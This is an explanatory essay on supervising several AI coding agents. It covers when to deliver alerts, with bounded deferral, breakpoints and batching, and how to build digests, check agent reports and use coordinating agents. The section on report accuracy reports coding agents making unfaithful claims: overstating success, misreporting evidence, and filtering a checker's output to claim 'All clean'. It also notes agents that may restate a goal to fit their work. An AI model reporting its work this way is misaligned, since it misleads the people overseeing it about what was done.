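5. If the timer runs out first, it alerts her anyway.

Suppose an agent asks its supervisor a question at 9:10, while she is writing, and the system can delay the alert for up to 10 minutes. If she finishes her paragraph at 9:13, she gets the alert then. If she is still writing at 9:20, the alert interrupts her. The agent may sit idle until she answers, so delaying alerts works well only if people usually become free within a few minutes.

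### How long people stay busy

*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) describes three studies at Microsoft on when to interrupt people. In the first, a program manager and a software developer watched recordings of their own office work and labelled each stretch high, medium or low for how disruptive an interruption would have been. The stretches labelled high lasted an average of 21 seconds for the program manager and 202 seconds for the developer.

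The researchers estimated that an alert arriving during one of these busy periods would wait an average of 11 seconds for the program manager and 101 seconds for the developer. These figures are half the average length of a busy period, which is the correct average wait only if all busy periods are equally long. If the lengths vary, the average wait is longer, because long busy periods take up more of the day and an alert is more likely to arrive during one.

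Their largest study covered 113 employees, 25 of them software developers. Each had written rules that defined when they were busy, using their computer activity and whether anyone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the software logged 4,803 busy periods. They lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52, and most ended within a minute or two. For an alert that arrives at a random moment in a busy period, the average remaining wait is

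(mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds

Horvitz and colleagues treated the lengths of the busy periods as an upper limit on the waits, but the average wait, though still under a minute, is longer than the average busy period.

But the rules may have made people look free too often. If a rule counts the developer as busy only while her document is in front, it marks her as free whenever she looks something up in a browser, even mid-sentence. The software developer who labelled a recording by hand stayed busy nearly five times as long as the average under the rules.

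The last study used one working week of email for a program manager and the lead of a software team. The researchers compared the arrival time of each message with a log of when the person was busy, then calculated how many alerts would have interrupted them under different limits on how long an alert could be deferred. With no deferral, 20 alerts would have reached the program manager and 80 would have reached the team lead during busy periods. With a limit of 4 minutes, those numbers fell to 4 and 0. For the messages that an email classifier rated most urgent, a limit of just over a minute would have spared the team lead every interruption.

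All of these results come from logs. The researchers did not delay anyone's real alerts, so they could not test whether people got more done, felt calmer or suffered from the delays. They later added bounded deferral to an email program but left the study of users' experiences for future work. Delays also matter less for email than for a blocked agent, because a message can wait in an inbox for four minutes without harm unless it is urgent.

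### The best length for the hold

Achlioptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to choose the limit. Let K be the extra harm of interrupting someone who is busy, f(t) the harm done by a delay of t minutes, and g(t) the probability that she is still busy after t minutes. With a limit of d minutes, the expected cost is

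W(d) = [K + f(d)] g(d) + ∫₀ᵈ f(t) [−g′(t)] dt

The term before the integral covers the case where she is still busy at the limit and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the cases where she becomes free earlier and suffers only the delay up to that point.

Differentiating W gives a simple test. Holding the alert a little longer is worthwhile as long as

K × (chance per minute that she becomes free) > harm per minute of further delay

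If the left side is always larger, the software should wait until she is free, however long that takes. If the right side is always larger, it should interrupt at once. Waiting up to a limit and then interrupting can be best only if the left side starts out larger and later falls below the right.

As before, the developer loses 5 minutes to an alert when she is busy and 1 minute when she is free, so K is 4. Suppose the lengths of her busy periods follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes, so her chance of becoming free is 1/m per minute, however long she has already been busy. Each minute of delay does c minutes of harm.

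She loses 1 minute to the alert in any case. With probability e^(−d/m), she is still busy at the limit and loses 4 more. The average delay is m(1 − e^(−d/m)), and each minute of it costs c. The total is

expected cost = 1 + 4e^(−d/m) + cm(1 − e^(−d/m)) = 1 + cm + (4 − cm)e^(−d/m)

As the limit d grows, e^(−d/m) shrinks from 1 towards 0. If cm is less than 4, this lowers the cost, so she should let the alert wait without limit. If cm is more than 4, it raises the cost, so the alert should interrupt her at once. A limit between these two extremes is never better than both of them.

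The table gives the expected cost, in minutes of working time, for two of her earlier events when her busy periods average 4 minutes.

| Longest hold | Design question (c = 0.2) | Error touching shared data (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 minutes | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 minutes | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| No limit | 1.8 | 9.0 |

The error should interrupt her, and the question should wait until she is free. But if her busy periods average more than 20 minutes, the question should interrupt her too, and if they average less than 2 minutes, the error should also wait. If she became free as quickly as the Microsoft employees did, holding the error would do less than 2 minutes of harm on average and save her 4 minutes.

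### When a limit helps

In that example, a limit never helps, because the harm per minute and the chance of becoming free both stay constant. With real agents, either can change during the wait.

The harm from delaying an answer often grows over time, because an agent with a question may have other work to do first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that rely on one person for answers. After asking a question, an agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer and search the records for the answer itself. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

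Suppose the invoice agent has 10 minutes of other work when it asks about refunds. Four colleagues need the fix, and each loses half their working time once the agent stops. Delay therefore does no harm for the first 10 minutes, then wastes 2 minutes of working time for each minute that passes. If the developer's busy periods average 4 minutes, K/m is 1, so the software should hold the alert for 10 minutes and then interrupt. The expected loss is 1.3 minutes, compared with 1.7 for waiting without limit and 5 for interrupting at once. Before alerting her, the software should also check that the question is still open, because the agent may have found the answer.

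Wang and colleagues also showed that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always identify which question the person should answer first. In 864 simulated cases, their method had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent system has good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

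Achlioptas and Horvitz analysed cases where the harm from delay follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The harm per minute usually crosses K/m twice. The best limit on waiting is the earlier crossing, unless waiting without limit is better overall. When there are fewer than two crossings, their procedure always sets no limit, which is sometimes wrong. For example, if a script is damaging data now and will finish in half an hour, the harm is greatest at the start, and interrupting at once may well be better.

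A limit on how long to hold an alert also helps if a developer who has been busy for a long time is likely to stay busy. Suppose four in five events arrive during a short busy spell, with 2 minutes left on average, and one in five during a long spell, with 40 minutes left on average. At first, her chance of becoming free is about 0.4 per minute. If an alert is still on hold after 9 minutes, she is 95% likely to be in a long spell, and the chance has fallen to 0.05 per minute. For the design question, waiting another minute then saves an expected 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 minutes, which equals the harm from the delay, so 9 minutes is the best limit. The expected loss is 2.3 minutes, compared with 2.9 without a limit.

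The Microsoft data fit this pattern slightly. Those busy periods had a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52, whereas the two would be equal in an exponential distribution. A limit also protects her if the detector breaks and never reports her as free, a failure the formulas leave out.

### Breakpoints

Software can also look for a breakpoint, a boundary between two units of a person's work, where an interruption is less disruptive. When psychologists showed people videos of everyday activities such as folding clothes and washing dishes, the viewers generally agreed on where one unit ended and the next began.

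Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, distinguish three sizes of breakpoint. A programmer reaches a coarse one when she leaves her code to use a media player, a medium one when she switches source files, and a fine one when she stops editing and compiles.

In an earlier experiment, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) predicted the best and worst moments to interrupt people during several computer tasks (*Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*). People interrupted at the predicted best moments resumed their tasks faster and were less annoyed. The researchers later found that interruptions at coarser breakpoints were even less disruptive. But in these experiments they controlled the tasks, located the breakpoints in advance and triggered each notification by hand.

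Oasis is their attempt to do this automatically. A program with a notification to deliver sends Oasis a request with a type of breakpoint and a maximum wait. For example, an email program might request the next fine breakpoint within five minutes. Every few seconds, Oasis compares the last 30 seconds of mouse, keyboard and program activity with statistical models of each type of breakpoint. When it detects a match or the time runs out, the email program can show its message. A program can also request the coarsest breakpoint in a given period. Oasis then uses past gaps between breakpoints to estimate whether a coarser one is likely to come in time.

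Breakpoints proved difficult to detect. The researchers built the models from about an hour and a half of activity from each of six people, half of them programming and half drawing diagrams. In tests on held-out parts of the programming data, the models found 71% of coarse breakpoints, 84% of medium ones and 96% of fine ones. But when six new people used the software, it agreed with them on the location of only about 40% of breakpoints. It was even worse at telling the types apart. Iqbal and Bailey (2007) had already reported this weakness in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*.

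The researchers then combined the data and trained new models to detect breakpoints of any type. These models found 59% of the breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing. Sixteen students used this version for about two hours each, either programming image filters or designing a leisure space. Each received 16 notifications, some immediately and some at the next breakpoint. When notifications waited for a breakpoint, students reported 20% less frustration and reacted 25% faster. Waiting delayed the notifications by about 90 seconds on average.

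This is good evidence that imperfect detection can still be useful. However, the faster reactions could make up for a 90-second hold only if people normally took six minutes to react. The researchers also measured how quickly people resumed their main task, but don't report an improvement. Holding every alert for 90 seconds would make each 18-minute cycle of the developer's agents about 8% longer. The delay is probably worthwhile if it keeps her from losing her place in the document.

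Students wanted to hear about their current task at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they still had it in mind, and about anything else after they had left the task. A question from the invoice agent is unrelated to the developer's document, so by this reasoning it should wait for a coarse breakpoint. But coarse breakpoints are rarer and the agent is blocked, so the developer may have to accept an interruption at a worse moment.

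Iqbal and Bailey suggest maximum waits of 114 seconds for a fine breakpoint, 158 for a medium one and 190 for a coarse one. These limits come from the median gaps between breakpoints in earlier recordings. Half the gaps were longer, so alerts would often reach the limit before a suitable breakpoint came. The developer should set longer limits when the event can wait.

### When AI assistants should offer help

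Several recent studies have tested the timing of unrequested suggestions from AI assistants. They show which moments developers find least annoying. They can't show how long an agent's question should wait, because a developer can ignore a suggestion with little consequence, while a blocked agent can't continue until it gets an answer.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, randomly assigned 65 students to one of three versions of a programming assistant. Each student used that version for 20 minutes and an ordinary chat assistant for 20 minutes. Two versions made suggestions after a 5-second pause in activity, but waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions. Only one of these two let students preview a suggested change in their own code. The third, persistent version waited only 5 seconds between suggestions and offered more of them.

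Students passed about 12% to 18% more tests with the proactive versions than with the ordinary assistant. 80% and 90% of students preferred the two patient versions to the ordinary assistant, but only 47% preferred the persistent one, a problem that measuring output alone would have missed. Timing alone may not explain the annoyance, because the persistent version also showed five suggestions at once instead of three and lacked some of the instructions about what to suggest. The ordinary assistant had no access to the student's code, which may explain part of the difference in tests passed.

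In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) compared particular moments for interrupting. They built Codellaborator, an agent that offers help after certain actions in a code editor, and recorded 398 of its interventions with 18 computer science students. The students engaged with 53%, ignored or failed to notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study of 15 professional developers. An AI assistant offered to improve their code 229 times, mostly after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

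| Moment | Study | Share that led to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| After pasting several lines | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| After writing a comment in the code | Pu and colleagues | 69% |
| After running the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| After a commit | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| After an unclear request to the AI | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| After declining an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

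Actions that finish something are mostly near the top, which supports using breakpoints. But a high rate doesn't guarantee a good moment. Comments also led to many disruptions, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and didn't want an answer. Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one compared these offers to advertising.

The assistant also offered different things at different moments. After a commit it offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it offered more help with what the developer had just turned down, so some of the difference may come from what it offered. Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in a conversation the assistant had started and 101 seconds in one they had started themselves. Timing may have helped, but developers may also have saved their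 harder questions for the conversations they started. Only 8 of the 18 machines in the study were still active by the fifth day, so the later results may come from the people who liked the assistant most.

Codellaborator also offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, assuming that idle people weren't thinking hard. This worked badly. Students said that during long periods of inactivity, they were probably thinking through a design or a problem.

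Chen and colleagues' patient versions used much shorter pauses, and most students liked them. This may be because those versions put one-line summaries in a side panel, which students could open or ignore. A pause in typing may justify putting an unobtrusive mark on the developer's screen, but not opening a window over her document.

Even well-timed interruptions can be disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated Codellaborator 3.8 for disruption on average, compared with 1.6 for a version that mostly waited for them to ask. A third version, with the same timing as Codellaborator but fewer visual signs of what the agent was doing, scored 4.6.

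### What simple timing rules can achieve

The Oasis models needed recordings labelled by people, but two deployments of a code-completion tool at a university research centre suggest that much simpler methods can help.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, varied how long a coding tool waited before making a suggestion. Once a minute, an AI model classified the developer as implementing or debugging. The delay ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for implementing and from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging, and it was shorter when the developer had recently accepted more suggestions.

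Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with the adaptive one. The fixed delay alone achieved more than three-quarters of the adaptive delay's improvement. The share of suggestions that developers rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Only nine developers used the tool enough to be counted. The three phases ran one after another, so growing familiarity with the tool may also have raised acceptance.

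In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the same researchers used signals such as typing speed, pauses and movement between files to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. The tool made no suggestion when acceptance looked unlikely. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the tool made about 35% fewer suggestions.

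Something besides the filter must have contributed to that rise between the two periods. Even if the filter had removed only unwanted suggestions, acceptance would have reached just 18.4 / 0.65 = 28%, assuming the developers otherwise behaved as before. Still, ordinary editor activity probably helps predict whether somebody is willing to look at a suggestion.

The developer will probably have to set up such rules herself. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) reviewed public documents on five coding products, including Jules, which is made by their employer, Google. They found no clear evidence that any of the products calculates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats staying silent as an explicit choice. They suggest combining signals such as which window is in use, how fast the person is editing, whether tests are running, the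 calendar, and which alerts the person has recently dismissed, but they haven't tested this approach.

### Starting limits for each event

The example with short and long busy spells gives reasonable starting limits for how long an alert should wait before interrupting. The best limit is 9 minutes for the design question, and it falls to 5 minutes if a colleague is waiting and the harm is three times as large. If each minute of delay does 2 minutes of harm, the alert should interrupt at once.

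| Event | Longest hold | How the setting can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Error that is still doing harm | None | It interrupts her for errors whose damage is already complete |
| Question or permission request that holds up a colleague | 5 minutes | She forgets to mark the session as urgent |
| Other question, permission request or error that blocks an agent | 10 minutes | During a long spell of writing, the agent waits 10 minutes and the alert interrupts her anyway |
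| Possible stall | No limit, but only when she is free | False alarms teach her to ignore it |
| Completion | No alert, unless a colleague is waiting | Finished work piles up unseen |

The permission requests in the table are the ones that remain after she has approved safe commands in advance. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These answers show when an agent should stop, but how soon she has to hear about it depends on what the delay holds up. If a permission request reaches its limit while she is busy, she may approve it just to get rid of it, so the alert should tell her that a decision is waiting but not include a button to approve it.

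Waiting for a free moment can make a weak alert worthwhile. The stall detector was right only 16% of the time, and a correct alert could save 8 minutes, so the expected saving is just over 1 minute per alert. She loses 5 minutes if an alert interrupts her writing and 1 minute if it arrives when she is free, so the alert is worthwhile only when she is free. Even then the margin is so small that she should improve the detector before turning these alerts on. The detector's timer also starts only when it notices the stall, which may be long after the agent stopped making progress.

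### Detecting busyness simply

She can begin with a short list of moments that usually mean she has finished something:

- she commits code or runs the tests;
- she moves from her document or editor to email or chat;
- a meeting in her calendar ends;
- she returns to the computer after a break.

The software treats her as busy until one of these happens, even if she pauses, because she may be thinking. A design document gives fewer signals than code, so she can also press a key when she finishes a section. If she forgets or puts it off, the alert still arrives when the limit is reached.

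Each signal can mislead. She may run the tests in the middle of an idea, or open chat only to check a fact for her document. A meeting may overrun. If she is away from her desk, she will miss an alert that appears and fades. When the computer has had no input for several minutes, the software should send urgent alerts to her phone and keep the rest until she returns.

Several alerts may be waiting when she becomes free. If they all appear at once, she may feel she has to clear them, as McFarlane's players did when they opened their queue. The software should show the most urgent one and how many others are waiting.

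For a week, the supervisor should log when each alert arose, when it reached her, what released it, and whether she was free when it arrived. If alerts often reach her in the middle of a thought, she should stop using the signal that released them. If most alerts arrive only when the timer expires, the software is probably failing to detect when she is free, or she is busy for longer than she assumed.

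The same log lets her check the 10-minute limit. Suppose it shows 20 alerts that were still on hold after 5 minutes. For the design question, waiting longer is worthwhile only if her chance of becoming free is above 0.05 per minute. At that rate, 4 or 5 of the 20 would reach her at a free moment in the next 5 minutes. If only one or two did, she should cut the limit to 5 minutes.

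## Batches, digests and coordinating agents

Holding an alert until the developer is free makes each interruption less disruptive, but she is still interrupted once for every request. To be interrupted less often, she could let the software batch requests, which means holding the notifications back and delivering them together.

### Experiments on batching

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested batching with 237 smartphone owners in India. Everybody got notifications as usual for a week. For the next two weeks, an app delivered notifications as usual to one group, every hour to a second, at 9am, 3pm and 9pm to a third, and not at all to a fourth. People could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening they answered questions about their day.

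The table shows average results for the two weeks. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from ordinary delivery.

| Measure | As usual | Hourly | Three a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications (1–7) | 2.86 | **2.39** | **2.32** | **2.07** |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | **37** | 46 |
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | **2.08** | 2.59 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | **2.42** | 2.94 |
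| Felt productive (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | **4.94** | 4.50 |
| Felt they were missing notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | **3.62** | **3.47** |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | **3.17** |
| Felt distracted (1–7) | 2.67 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.79 |

Getting notifications in three batches a day left people calmer and more attentive, though more worried about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other detectable effect. Getting no notifications at all made people more anxious without improving their attention. No schedule changed how much people enjoyed their work or how connected they felt to others.

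Productivity here means people's own rating of their day. Fitz and colleagues also compared more than twenty outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance. They excluded 108 people who answered too few surveys, although people in the treatment groups were as likely to finish as those in the control group.

Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students, to check email three times a day with alerts off for one week, and as often as they could with alerts on for another. Half did the weeks in the opposite order. People reported 4.7 checks a day in the limited week and 12.5 in the other, and answered about as many emails in both.

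Daily stress was slightly lower in the limited week (1.46 against 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4), and people felt less distracted by email. They didn't feel more productive, and looking back, they rated the week as a whole just as stressful. Kushlev and Dunn recruited only people who had some freedom over when to check email. They warn that checking less could increase stress in jobs that depend on constant updates, such as stockbroking.

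Later results are mixed. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (2022) describes a trial at a Dutch financial firm, where batching reduced interruptions and emotional exhaustion, but the effects wore off after two weeks. Exhaustion fell most among people who got a lot of email and those who believed that nobody expected an instant reply. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 205 people, in which turning off phone notifications for a week didn't change how often people checked their phones or how productive they felt, but increased their fear of missing out. There is reasonable evidence that batching can make a day less stressful, and very little evidence that it helps people get more done.

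### When the sender has stopped work

Unlike most emails, a blocked agent's question holds up work until somebody answers it. On the schedule that helped people most in the Indian study, a question that the invoice agent asked at 9:10 would reach the developer at 3pm. Even hourly delivery would be slow for agents that run for 12 minutes at a time, and it barely helped participants. The developer's fear of missing something would also be justified.

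Suppose agents send ten requests an hour and the software delivers them in batches every 30 minutes. The supervisor is interrupted twice an hour instead of ten times, but each request waits up to 30 minutes for delivery, or 15 on average. The ten requests together wait 150 minutes, so if each one stops an agent, batching alone keeps two and a half agents idle on average.

The developer's three agents couldn't produce ten requests an hour on this schedule anyway, because each can contribute at most one request to a batch. The next table uses the same varying 12-minute runs as the earlier queueing model. For the batches, it assumes that every request takes her exactly 6 minutes and that requests arriving while she works through one batch wait for the next.

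| Arrangement | Requests handled per hour | Her free minutes per hour | Average free stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, answered immediately | 7.9 | 13 | 4 minutes |
| Two agents, answered immediately | 6.0 | 24 | 6 minutes |
| Three agents, every 30 minutes | 4.8 | 31 | 15 minutes |

Batching gives her stretches long enough to write in, but her agents get about 40% less done. Two agents whose questions she answered promptly would get more done than three whose questions she batched. So she should batch questions from blocked agents only when her own work matters more than theirs, such as on the morning her design document is due.

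Notices of finished work that nobody is waiting for are much better candidates for batching, as are the assumptions that agents write down and act on without asking. The supervisor's document can wait while she clears a batch, unlike McFarlane's game.

### Grouping by project

Batching means she has to find her place in the document again less often, but it doesn't by itself reduce the time she spends recalling the agents' tasks. Suppose a batch holds five requests, two about invoices, two about the upgrade and one about the slow tests. If she answers them in the order they arrived and the project changes every time, she needs five 2-minute recalls and five 4-minute answers, which fill the half-hour.

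If the software sorts the same batch by project, she recalls each project once and needs 26 minutes. If all five requests were about invoices, she would need only 22 minutes. These figures hold only if one recall covers everything in a project, which is optimistic for a large one.

If each project has one agent, and that agent is blocked after a single question, there are no questions to group. Grouping helps when several agents work on the same project, or when an agent can save up questions while it does other work.

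### What to put in a digest

For finished work, a digest is more useful than a pile of separate notifications. It should cover six things for each task:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Result | What works now, set beside the goal she wrote at the start |
| Decisions | Each choice, who made it, and any assumption that nobody has confirmed |
| Checks | What ran, on which version, with a link to the full output |
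| Failures | Abandoned attempts, and checks that failed or never ran |
| Open questions | What she has to decide, by when, and what is waiting for it |
| Unreviewed work | Changes and findings that no person has examined |

The developer's digest at noon might look like this:

**Refund totals: finished, not reviewed**

- **Goal:** invoices show the right total after a refund.
- **Result:** totals are right after full refunds. Partial refunds are untested.
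- **Decisions:** a refund counts in the month of the repayment (you, 9:20). Amounts round to the nearest cent (agent's assumption).
- **Checks:** all 212 billing tests passed on version 4e1c. Full output linked.
- **Failures:** the first fix broke credit notes, so the agent undid it.
- **Open question:** should customers who got a wrong invoice receive a new one? Nothing is waiting for this.
- **Unreviewed:** 6 files, 140 changed lines.

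**Database upgrade: blocked since 11:40.** It needs permission to delete an old table. The export ticket is waiting for it.

**Slow tests: running.** It needs nothing from you.

The software should copy the goal from her note, because an agent that has drifted from the task may describe the goal to fit what it did, and the result will then seem to match. The most useful words in this example are probably "partial refunds are untested", because the goal covers all refunds and she could easily have missed the gap after seeing 212 passing tests. In a real digest, the blocked upgrade should come first.

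### How accurate agents' reports are

A digest is only as reliable as the reports it summarizes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from a public collection of real coding sessions and compared them with records of what the agents did. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it claimed more than they supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

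If reports are independent, a digest of three has about a 75% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim. With six, the chance is 94%.

The researchers also examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
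| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12% | An agent presented a suspected cause of silent audio as an established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check covered an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the older version was healthy. The errors are hard to spot because a supervisor who looks for signs of activity will find plenty. After a user objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

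The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies. An unsupported claim can also turn out to be true. But Yang and colleagues counted reports as clean when they couldn't settle a doubtful claim, which would make the 37% figure too low.

A larger study suggests that inaccurate reporting by agents isn't going away by itself. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate reporting featured in 23% of these episodes. From February 2025, objections became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise was not statistically significant within editor sessions or terminal sessions alone, so a shift from one to the other may explain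 part of it.

The study includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about. In 1,504 episodes, covering all kinds of problems, the log showed how the problem ended. Agents corrected themselves unprompted in only 3% of these episodes, and after the developer objected in 91%. An agent that gives a wrong report will usually not withdraw it unless the supervisor objects.

### Checking a report

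The developer can't verify every sentence, so she should start with the claims she is about to act on. For the refund digest, she could do the following:

1. **Pick out the claims that matter.** Before merging the fix, she needs to know that the totals are right and that the tests passed. The broken first attempt matters much less.
2. **Match the evidence to the version.** She confirms that 4e1c is the version she is about to merge. An agent may have tested one version and then changed it.
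3. **Open the full output.** She looks for skipped tests and warnings. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run.
4. **Try the result.** She refunds an invoice in the test system, once in full and once in part. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
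5. **Give the remaining claims to a second model.** It should compare each claim with the session's records and quote the evidence for every problem it finds.
6. **Write down the verdict.** She marks each task as accepted, sent back or unverified, so that nobody later mistakes the agent's report for a checked result.

The fifth step can save a lot of reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common problems to look for. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The published scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful, so the detector with the list still missed around 60 of them.

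In *My Robot Army* (2026), Conor Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further and argues that people should stop reading code unless it is critical. He recommends running quick checks first, then having a model from a different family review the code and give evidence for every finding. This order is sensible, but because the detector misses some problems, the developer should still try the result herself when a mistake would be serious.

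### Matching every task to an outcome

Checking reports won't show what happened to a task that has no report, so the developer should match every task she started to an outcome at the end of the day. She takes the list of tasks from the session history, because an agent's summary may leave out a task she has forgotten.

Suppose she had three tasks left over from yesterday and started eight today:

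| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Left over from yesterday | 3 |
| Started today | 8 |
| **Total to account for** | **11** |
| Accepted | 4 |
| Finished, waiting for review | 2 |
| Blocked, with the question written down | 1 |
| Still running | 2 |
| Dropped on purpose | 1 |
| **Total accounted for** | **10** |

One task is missing. She goes through the session history and finds that at 11:20 she asked an agent whether any customers still use an old export format. The agent finished in six minutes, but she never reopened the session to read the answer. Because the agent changed no code, there was no branch to remind her.

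In *Running Many Agents Is a Management Problem*, Tailor AI co-founder Chris Fong writes that his team now opens a ticket for every piece of work, including investigations, because one investigation without a ticket left no record and somebody repeated it a month later. Every night, an automated job writes a summary of the day from the team's code, tickets, call recordings and sales records. The summary lists work under the person who directed it, even if an agent did it.

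The developer should also run the match in the other direction, checking that every new branch, merged change and altered setting belongs to a task on her list. She would then catch a stray change like the one that blocked Snijder's work.

Finally, she gives each unfinished task a next step and a date, or drops it. Otherwise the same tasks will reappear on the list every evening. The blogger Cate, whose agents produce about 50 sets of changes a day, found that some work stalled when it was 80% done. In *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (2026), she describes searching the task board for these items and getting them finished. She was travelling and not creating new work, which made it much clearer what was stuck.

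### Groth's orchestrators

A coordinating agent directs other agents and passes on to the human supervisor only what it can't settle. It can do much of what a batch or digest does, but continuously.

Oskar Groth runs Cindori, a one-person software company. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), he describes how he used to run several agents himself and carry information between them. He would read a bug report in his customer support session, paste it into a coding session, and try to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

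At the end of August 2026, he began giving each project an orchestrator, an agent that does none of the building itself. It starts a separate session for each piece of work, collects the questions and follow-up tasks, and brings them to him in one conversation. It also keeps a list of current priorities on GitHub. He later added an orchestrator for the whole company above these, which sends new work to the right place, follows up on stalled work, and gives him one digest each morning of what needs his attention.

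This saved him from copying messages and checking a dozen sessions. The first version, in OpenAI's Codex, worked only fairly well, and he still often opened individual sessions. He moved to Claude Code when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which he says delegates and follows up better.

Commits to Groth's main product, Backdrop, rose from 363 between January and early September to 2,028 in two weeks from the end of September. These counts exaggerate the increase in output, because he used to work for a day or more before committing, and agents commit in much smaller steps.

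Groth could also have reviewed little of this work himself. Another of his products, Sensei, had 662 sets of changes merged in five days. Reviewing them at 4 minutes each would have taken him almost nine hours a day. A fresh agent does the reviewing instead, so quality depends heavily on agents checking other agents. Even so, Groth describes himself as the bottleneck now.

### Zehentleitner's head agent

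*Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (2026), by Oliver Zehentleitner, gives a fuller account of what went wrong. Zehentleitner was building an application that answers questions about a user's documents, with citations. Six agents each built one part, such as the accounts or the user interface. A seventh, the head agent, divided up the work, reviewed and merged the changes, and handled releases. Zehentleitner mostly talked to the head agent, which brought him results and questions, so he didn't have to remember which session was handling which problem.

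The project took 78 hours from first commit to handover, of which he spent 20 to 24 on planning, decisions, feedback and testing. The seven sessions recorded a total of 138.5 hours of activity, so on average fewer than two were active at once, although the 78 hours presumably include nights. The agents merged more than 650 sets of changes. If he had spent all of his 20 to 24 hours on them, he would have had about two minutes for each.

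The head agent did not prevent every conflict. Agents working in parallel made conflicting edits to shared files, a change to the user interface could go out before the server code it relied on, and the release tools had bugs. Zehentleitner had to correct the tools or the review process each time.

One rule worked as he intended. An agent could read or change real users' data only if he approved it in that agent's own session, and approval relayed by another agent didn't count. When the head agent asked another agent for something that needed this approval but didn't have it, that agent refused.

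Zehentleitner also used the product himself and found faults that the tests had missed. The application built a chart from sources he had deselected, gave only the length of the first segment of an audio file, and let some paragraphs of its reports skip verification. A coordinating agent had saved him most of the messages, but it couldn't replace his own use of the product.

### What a coordinating agent may settle

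The developer's coordinating agent could answer questions that her ticket or an earlier decision already covers. If each answer takes her 1 minute to check and each wrong one takes 15 minutes to correct, as with an agent's written assumptions, the coordinating agent saves her time when it is right more than two-thirds of the time. But if it gives the same wrong answer to three agents, she may have three repairs to make, and it would then need to be right about eight times in nine to save her time.

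A coordinating agent shouldn't approve anything that the supervisor would want to approve herself, such as spending money or changing shared data. The other agents should send urgent errors directly to her, because otherwise she would miss errors from all of them if the coordinating agent stalled.

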